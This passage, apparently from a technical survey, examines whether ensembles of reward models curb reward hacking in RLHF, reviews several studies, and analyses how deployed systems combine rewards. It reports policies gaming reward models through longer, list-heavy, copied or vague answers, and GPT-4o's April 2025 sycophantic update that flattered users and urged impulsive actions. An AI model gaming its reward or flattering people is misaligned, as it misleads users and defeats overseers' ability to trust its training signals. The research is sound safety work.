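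The experiments also differed in what they measured. Lavaland counted contact with lava but not whether the agent reached the target, so it missed any loss in task performance caused by caution. UBP2's test counted only completed tasks, so it missed any harm that caution prevented. Regret under the true reward would include both effects, but of these experiments, only Regan and Boutilier's used it to compare minimax regret with maximin.

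## Experiments with ensembles of language reward models

Experiments on language models have no written true reward to measure regret against, so they need a substitute. Gao and colleagues introduced the usual one, in which a large reward model, called the *gold* model, takes the place of people. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this design for the first study of whether ensembles reduce reward hacking in language models. It has five steps:

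1. The starting language model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as the preferred answer.
3. Several smaller reward models learn from these preferences.
4. A policy optimizes the smaller models' combined score.
5. The gold model scores the policy's answers at regular intervals.

If the combined score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the smaller models. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

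Step 4 can take two forms. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, often using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The KL divergence measures how far either method has moved from the starting model. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning can exceed 100, which best-of-n could reach only with about 10^44 answers per prompt.

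The weak point of the design is the gold model, which supplies both the training labels and the final grade. It is a neural network trained on people's choices, so it makes errors too. The experiment can detect errors that the smaller models add, but not the ones they learn from the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, the smaller models learn to overrate them too, the policy writes longer answers, and the gold score goes up, so the experiment records reward hacking as an improvement.

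### Three combining rules and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The reward models learned from comparisons on 46,000 prompts. Human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so Coste and colleagues also made a noisy version of the data by flipping a quarter of the labels. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. The policy optimized the members' mean score, their lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance.

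With best-of-n selection and 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher with clean labels and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

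Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced its performance significantly.

The members' disagreement during training suggests why the mean was less safe. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when the objective penalized variance. An answer that one member greatly overrates can have a high mean, and a policy that optimizes the mean will find such answers.

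Random flips are a mild kind of noise, though, because they don't favour any particular type of answer, as people's mistakes often do. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project with 60,000 human comparisons of summaries, in which the trained model copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed annotators who were short of time and preferred copied sentences because they were quick to check. Every member of an ensemble trained on such labels would learn to reward copying.

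### Where the members' differences come from

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree about it. Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement tracks error by using it to decide which comparisons people should label. Christiano and colleagues had done this for simulated robots and video games, and it reduced the number of labels needed in around three quarters of their tasks. Gleave and Irving tried it on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 417 million parameters. Their system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most for labeling, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

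To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on all the human data, which let them calculate exactly how wrong each prediction was. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 percent of the variation in error. They suspected the members were too alike, because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

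In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set each version's starting weights and the sample of text it was trained on. They then fine-tuned each version five times on people's preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

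All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in the training data. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, and their agreement fell further as reinforcement learning proceeded. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed nearly all of the difference between them.

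Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. In the other, each member had its own pretraining. They measured how often the selected summary beat one from the starting model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
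| Ensemble, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining raised the gain from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points. It also helped in reinforcement learning. The judge's scores fell during training for many of the ensembles with shared pretraining, but among those with separate pretraining, they fell only for ensembles of the smallest reward models.

The main judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it has the weakness of a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on this data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles significantly above single reward models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's ratings did. This is direct evidence that a judge trained on the same data as the reward models can make a policy look better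 than it is.

### Errors that every member learned

Even separate pretraining left some forms of reward hacking untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers differed sharply from both the starting model's answers and the preference data, and found five:

- **Lists.** About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the share was about 50 percent.
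- **Length.** Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that a summary had in common with its source also doubled.
- **Brevity.** On another task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became much shorter.
- **Vagueness.** Those same summaries left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The preference data contained a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying. All the reward models learned it, and optimization then pushed the policy far outside the data, where every model extrapolated in the same direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging can't remove a shared error like this. For the factual accuracy task, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small gains from any ensemble. They suspect that short answers earned high scores so easily that every reward model led to the same policy.

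### New data or more members

In all these experiments, the reward models stayed fixed while the policy trained. Developers often repeat the process instead, collecting preferences on the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Coste and colleagues left open whether an ensemble would still help when the reward model is retrained this way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines that question with a similar gold-model design.

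The experiments ran for four rounds, each with new preferences on 1,000 prompts, and most were repeated with eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million. Each ensemble consisted of the reward models from all the rounds so far. Its members differed more from one another than those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, because each was trained on answers from a different policy.

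Optimizing the mean score of the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest one. Training a single reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds worked best. One possible reason is that the older models had not been trained on answers like those of the current policy, so averaging diluted the score of the one model that had. Pooling keeps the old data and lets a single model learn from it together with the new.

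The ensembles did better with reward models of 160 million parameters. Both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. When the policy restarted from its original state in each round, every way of combining the preference data did much better in the fourth round than in the first. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained.

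*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a policy can settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In the paper's small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. The paper proposes lowering an answer's score when the reward model is overconfident about it. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, a version that used the correct preferences to measure overconfidence won 63 percent of decided comparisons against standard repeated training. A version that estimated overconfidence from the reward model's latest update won 55 percent. The paper does not compare either version with an ensemble.

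Differences in training may explain why the two studies got different results. In their most robust variant, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from its original state in each round and retrained the whole reward model on all the data. Gauthier and colleagues kept training the same policy and adjusted only the reward model's final layer. Wolf and colleagues found that policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimized.

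More data can also help in the middle of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, began reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons, then switched partway through to one of three others trained on 20,000 or 80,000. After 20 to 30 more steps, the gold reward rose and the gap between learned and gold reward narrowed in all nine runs, most of all with 80,000 comparisons. But answers also became longer and more heavily formatted under all three replacements, so better reward models did not remove the usual incentives toward length and formatting.

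The same paper gives a way to predict what a change of reward model will do before anyone pays for a training run. The developer samples about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and the new reward model. The forecast for any feature of the answers, such as their length, is then:

change in the feature ≈ constant × average covariance, within each prompt, of the feature and (new score − old score)

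In the main experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered how much a reward model valued headers, lists and other features. The forecast had a consistent sign for 20 of the changes in the policy's behaviour, and it predicted the direction of each correctly. They did not test it on an ensemble, but the formula needs only two sets of scores. If an ensemble overrates lists by exactly as much as the single model it replaces, this shared bias adds no covariance between lists and the difference in scores, so it gives no reason to forecast fewer lists. The method is less reliable for predicting the gap between learned and gold reward. It ranked the altered reward models correctly on this gap over the first 30 steps, but the ranking had reversed by step 200.

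### Three small reward models against one large one

An ensemble of five models costs more than a single model of the same size, so a fair test gives the single model the same resources. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made roughly this comparison. Their ensemble combined three smaller reward models through a variance penalty, and they chose the sizes to keep the total capacity under control. A gold model judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers written by people:

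| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble of three | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
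| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble lost to the single reward model in all four summary settings, by 7.3 to 25.5 percentage points. It won in both settings with general instructions, by 11.4 and 4.6 points, but without really improving the policies. Training on the single reward model made the instruction policies worse than they were at the start, while training on the ensemble left them about where they began.

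Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, so the exact margins are uncertain. Smaller members are less accurate, which could explain the losses, but Ono and colleagues report that larger members did not improve the ensemble's worst result, 6.1 percent for Pythia 1B.

Their own method hedges across reward functions without training more than one. Training raises the probability of an answer that scores above the average of a group of answers to the same prompt, and lowers it for one that scores below. An answer's lead over that average is its *advantage*. Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign of the advantage flipped:

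- radius = |advantage| / distance between the answer's internal features and the group's average
- weight = 1 − ε / radius

ε sets the size of the change to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers are each a distance of 4 from the group's average. An answer with an advantage of 2 has a radius of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, so it counts almost fully. An answer with an advantage of 0.2 has a radius of 0.05 and a weight of −1, so training treats it as slightly worse than average.

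This amounts to taking the worst case over every reward function within ε of the fitted one, separately for each answer. Ono and colleagues deliberately let the opponent pick a new hypothesis for every answer, which looked needlessly pessimistic earlier. They prove that a single opponent shared by all answers applies the same correction to reliable and unreliable scores.

The method beat the single reward model in five of the six settings and came within a point of it in the sixth. It also beat the ensemble in all six, with almost no extra computing time. It still depends on a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method. Because Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the gold model's judgments, a developer without a gold model might do worse with any of them.

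### Cheaper ways to combine reward models

Running several reward models during training takes time and memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving all members a shared network and a separate final layer each. It then takes the lowest of their scores. The members therefore share even more than those of Gleave and Irving, who fine-tuned the whole of each network.

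Ramé and colleagues proposed a different way to save compute, called weight-averaged reward models (WARM). It averages the members' internal parameters, known as weights, instead of their scores. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one member. However, averaging weights can give a different result from averaging scores. Suppose two networks both turn a positive input x into a score of 3x, one by multiplying by 1 and then by 3, the other by 3 and then by 1. Their average score is 3x, but the network with averaged weights multiplies by 2 twice and returns 4x. The method therefore needs members with similar weights, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on it has covered only members with shared pretraining.

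Ramé and colleagues found that WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, outperformed ordinary ensembles. Wolf and colleagues did not see this advantage when they averaged the weights of reward models from successive rounds. Averaging the weights worked about as well as averaging the scores, except for some difference at moderate KL divergences. They note that their reward models were trained on answers from very different policies, a condition not covered in earlier tests of the method.

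Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety of an ensemble into a single reward model. They turn part of each layer into eight parallel copies, called *experts*. One expert is always active, and for each word or word fragment the model also activates two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preferences, they merge the eight experts into one using a weighted average, with 75 percent of the weight on the always-active expert.

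Fu and Xue compared policies trained on the merged model with policies trained on ensembles of four separate reward models, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The version with six active experts won 22.0 percent of comparisons against the ensemble's mean and lost 17.6 percent, with ties in the rest. It won 23.9 percent and lost 13.7 percent against the variance penalty, and won 28.3 percent and lost 11.5 percent against the minimum. The version with four active experts won only 11.8 percent against the mean and lost 17.1 percent. Both versions had higher gold scores than WARM for most of training.

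Fu and Xue did not directly compare the ensembles' policies with one trained on a single reward model, but they did compare the reward models' accuracy. In predicting people's choices between helpful answers, the single model was right 44.6 percent of the time and the mean of four models was right 55.0 percent of the time. The single model was a poor baseline because it did worse than chance, so the ensemble's higher accuracy is weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-trained reward model.

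The costs are clearer:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
| Eight experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 0.91 seconds |
| Eight experts, merged | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

### What the benefit depends on

No combining rule performed best in every study. In Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels, the minimum and the variance penalty held up best. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally the worst, although cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Fu and Xue's merged model beat the mean by the smallest margin and the minimum by the largest. Pessimism may help mainly when the members are small or the labels noisy, because much of the members' disagreement is then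 random error that a policy can exploit. With better members, taking the minimum discards most of the ensemble's information.

Taking the minimum also requires a precaution that taking the mean does not. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it compares the answers, so one member may score every answer to some prompt 5 points higher than the others do. That member's score will then almost never be the minimum, so it will have little effect on the ranking, whereas the mean rises equally for all the answers and still ranks them the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

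The strength of optimization matters at least as much as the rule. Afrin and Shihab's bound implies that five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can choose among about 100 answers with no more overstatement than a single judge choosing among 16. An ensemble therefore lets a developer optimize harder before errors outweigh the gains, but there is still a limit. This fits the experiments, in which cautious ensembles withstood best-of-12,500 selection but still needed a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

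Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model costs little compared with pretraining a larger one. In their tests, an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and from more data, though they saw little benefit beyond four or five members. But members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share the most errors, and the more varied ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues required five separate pretraining runs. For a developer who can still collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, Wolf and colleagues' results favour doing that first. An ensemble makes more sense when new labels are unavailable or unreliable, and Ono and colleagues' results are a reason to test it against one larger reward model before relying on it.

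## What deployed language models show

Developers of released language models seldom publish comparisons between training a model with a committee of reward models and training the same model with only one. Some describe which reward models or graders they combined. These accounts can show how developers combine rewards and how a combination can fail, but not how much a committee helps.

The ensembles in the previous section consisted of rival hypotheses about one objective, but the scores that developers combine often measure different objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether unlimited, error-free data would make the scores agree. Two models of helpfulness would come to agree, so a disagreement between them means that at least one is wrong. A helpfulness score and a safety score would still disagree about clear instructions for building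 a bomb, and both would be right. Combining scores is hedging in the sense used so far only in the first case, because in the second the weights reflect priorities rather than uncertainty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in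 GPT‑4o*.

In its shorter account, OpenAI blames the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account explains how this could have happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and popular with users. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept the flattery down.

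OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or a version trained without the new signal, so its explanation is plausible, but the cause has not been isolated. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used in the release decision measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions and later said that this was the wrong decision.

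OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as one of the measures in such trials and as the source of the new reward. The trial therefore had the same weakness as a gold model trained on the same preferences as the reward models it evaluates. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the trial then shows an improvement. The expert testers' judgment did not depend on those ratings.

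### How a new signal can outvote a protective one

OpenAI writes of the signals' "relative weighting", which suggests a weighted sum, although it gives no formula. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 7 and a flattering one at 5, while user feedback scores them at 6 and 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sum can fail:

| Rule | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
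|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 7.0 | 5.0 | Candid |
| Sum with 20% weight on feedback | 6.8 | 6.0 | Candid |
| Sum with 40% weight on feedback | 6.6 | 7.0 | Flattering |
| Lower of the two scores | 6.0 | 5.0 | Candid |
| Sum with 40% on feedback, but reject any answer with a primary score below 6 | 6.6 | Rejected | Candid |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once feedback has more than a third of the weight, even though its primary score never changes. Smaller weights already weaken the preference for the candid answer, because training responds to the size of its lead. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the primary signal alone multiplies the odds of the candid answer over the flattering one by about 55. That factor falls to about 5 with 20 percent of the weight on feedback, and to 0.45 with 40 percent, so training then favours flattery. Two new signals that both reward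 flattery this much, each with 20 percent of the weight, would have the same effect as one with 40 percent, but a developer who tested each separately would see the candid answer score higher both times. That fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

This example suggests that a minimum or a veto would have stopped the new signal from overriding the primary one, though OpenAI has not reported this. The minimum also needs comparable scales, as it does in an ensemble. If user feedback scored every answer 3 points lower, flattery would win by 5 to 3. A veto based on the primary signal alone avoids this problem, because rescaling the feedback cannot affect it. But the veto works only if the primary signal gives sycophantic answers a low absolute score, and that signal may only have ranked them slightly below candid ones. A veto on rewards also would not undo whatever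 the changes to memory contributed to the sycophancy.

OpenAI planned to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, which changes the weights on the reward signals but may still add them together. Its new release process is closer to a veto, because OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. These measures can keep a bad model from being released, but they apply to the finished model, so they don't make training less likely to produce one.

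### Whether one objective can make up for another

Meta built something close to a veto into the reward for Llama 2, a family of openly released models. Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each (*Llama 2*, 2023). The helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2 percent of people's choices about helpfulness, compared with 56.2 percent for the safety model. For choices about safety, the safety model was correct 64.5 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8 percent. The two models measure different objectives, so using both is not hedging.

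Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Meta combined them as follows:

- Use the safety score if the prompt carries a tag for prompts likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Suppose an untagged prompt gets two answers, a risky one that scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and a duller one that scores 0.40 and 0.60. The risky answer has the higher plain average, 0.525 to 0.50. Under Meta's rule, the risky answer gets its safety score of 0.10 and the duller one gets its helpfulness score of 0.40, so extra helpfulness can't make up for the low safety score.

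On Meta's safety test data, 89 percent of the answers below the safety threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.16 is scored only on helpfulness, so training doesn't reward making it safer. The rule can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one, because it compares safety scores directly with helpfulness scores although the two haven't been put on a common scale. For example, an answer with a safety score of 0.10 ranks above a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Meta rescaled the combined scores afterwards, but that doesn't change their order.

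The report on a newer model, *GLM-5* (2026) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, leaves the same question open. It lists three objectives for the model's general training: basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" (empathetic, natural-sounding answers) and quality on particular tasks. It calls correctness a prerequisite because a polished answer with factual errors can still mislead. But it describes the reward only as a blend, without weights or a formula. If the blend is a weighted sum, a warm but wrong answer can score higher than a correct one, much as flattery does in the example above.

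GLM-5's reward also mixes three kinds of grader: fixed rules, conventional reward models, and language models that write out an evaluation. Fixed rules are precise but can check only a few things. Conventional reward models are easier to exploit than the language models but give more stable scores. When two of these graders judge the same quality of the same answer, their scores are rival hypotheses about it, and their errors may be less alike than those of five copies of one reward model. Zhipu AI does not report how often the graders overlap in this way or how the mix compares with a single kind of grader. For mathematics, science and coding problems, it chooses a judge or testing system based on the problem's subject and source, which divides up the work instead of hedging.

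Zhipu AI also added expert-written answers as examples of style, after observing that training only on machine-written answers tends to produce verbose, formulaic text. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies drifted in a similar way. Outside examples can counter this drift even if all the graders are biased towards such text.

### Rival hypotheses in released models

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, comes closest to hedging as defined earlier. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports the use of an improved version of WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. These models all learned from human feedback to estimate what people prefer, so they are rival hypotheses about one objective. The hedge is mild because averaging leaves a single reward model, so training can no longer take the lowest score or penalize disagreement. Gemma 3's other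 rewards measure different things, namely whether code runs correctly and whether a mathematical answer is right.

In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the largest Gemma 3 model had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for the largest Gemma 2 model. The team also changed the architecture, the training data and much of the rest of the training, so the gain can't be credited to the averaged reward models. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage of training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new mode for step-by-step reasoning. It doesn't mention reward models in that description, so readers can't tell whether the team still averages them.

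Meta used a rival reward hypothesis only for monitoring. While training Llama 2 on its own reward models, it also tracked the score from a more general one, trained on a variety of public preference data. A rise in the first score without a rise in the second would have suggested reward hacking, but *Llama 2* reports no such divergence. The general model was not part of the reward, so the policy gained nothing by exploiting its errors. However, Meta's own reward models had also learned partly from public data, so they could share errors with the general model that this check would miss. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2 had a smaller lead over ChatGPT than with Meta's reward models, though it still won more than 60 percent of the time.

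### One judge with many criteria

Several recent developers grade answers using written criteria called *rubrics*. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers against three sets of criteria. One covers the company's core values for the assistant, another aims to prevent reward hacking, and staff wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. The criteria represent different objectives, but a single judge applies them all, so the resulting scores are not independent. For example, if the judge is biased toward confident prose, it may overrate such prose under every criterion.

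Moonshot AI can mark a criterion as mandatory, but the model may still weigh it against its own "internal priors", so even a mandatory criterion is not a firm veto. The company's main safeguard is to keep updating the judge during training with evidence from outside the rubrics, using tasks whose answers a program can check. This should correct errors that show up on those tasks, but the improvement must also carry over to creative writing and other work that no program can check.

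DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further and dropped conventional reward models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the network that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, and training improves both skills together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and reports that the method needs few human annotations, but its account of the method includes no comparison with separate judges. This design has the greatest risk of shared error, because a model that misses a mistake while writing may also miss it while grading. The risk is lower for tasks that rules or test cases can check, since DeepSeek uses those checks where it can.

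DeepSeek does combine several policies. It trains more than ten specialists in different subjects, then trains one final model to imitate them by minimizing

weighted sum, over the specialists, of the KL divergence from the final model to that specialist

If every specialist had a say on every prompt, this formula would act somewhat like a veto. When the weights add up to 1, the best final model gives each answer a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. If two equally weighted specialists give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean is about 0.0095, so the one low probability almost rules the answer out. Consensus sampling similarly rejects an output that only one model would produce.

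DeepSeek, by contrast, wants the final model to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code, so the specialists seldom need to agree. GLM-5's training ends with a similar step, in which the model learns from its own earlier versions to recover skills that later training had weakened. Both methods merge policies that are good at different things, but neither protects against one of those policies having been trained on a wrong reward.
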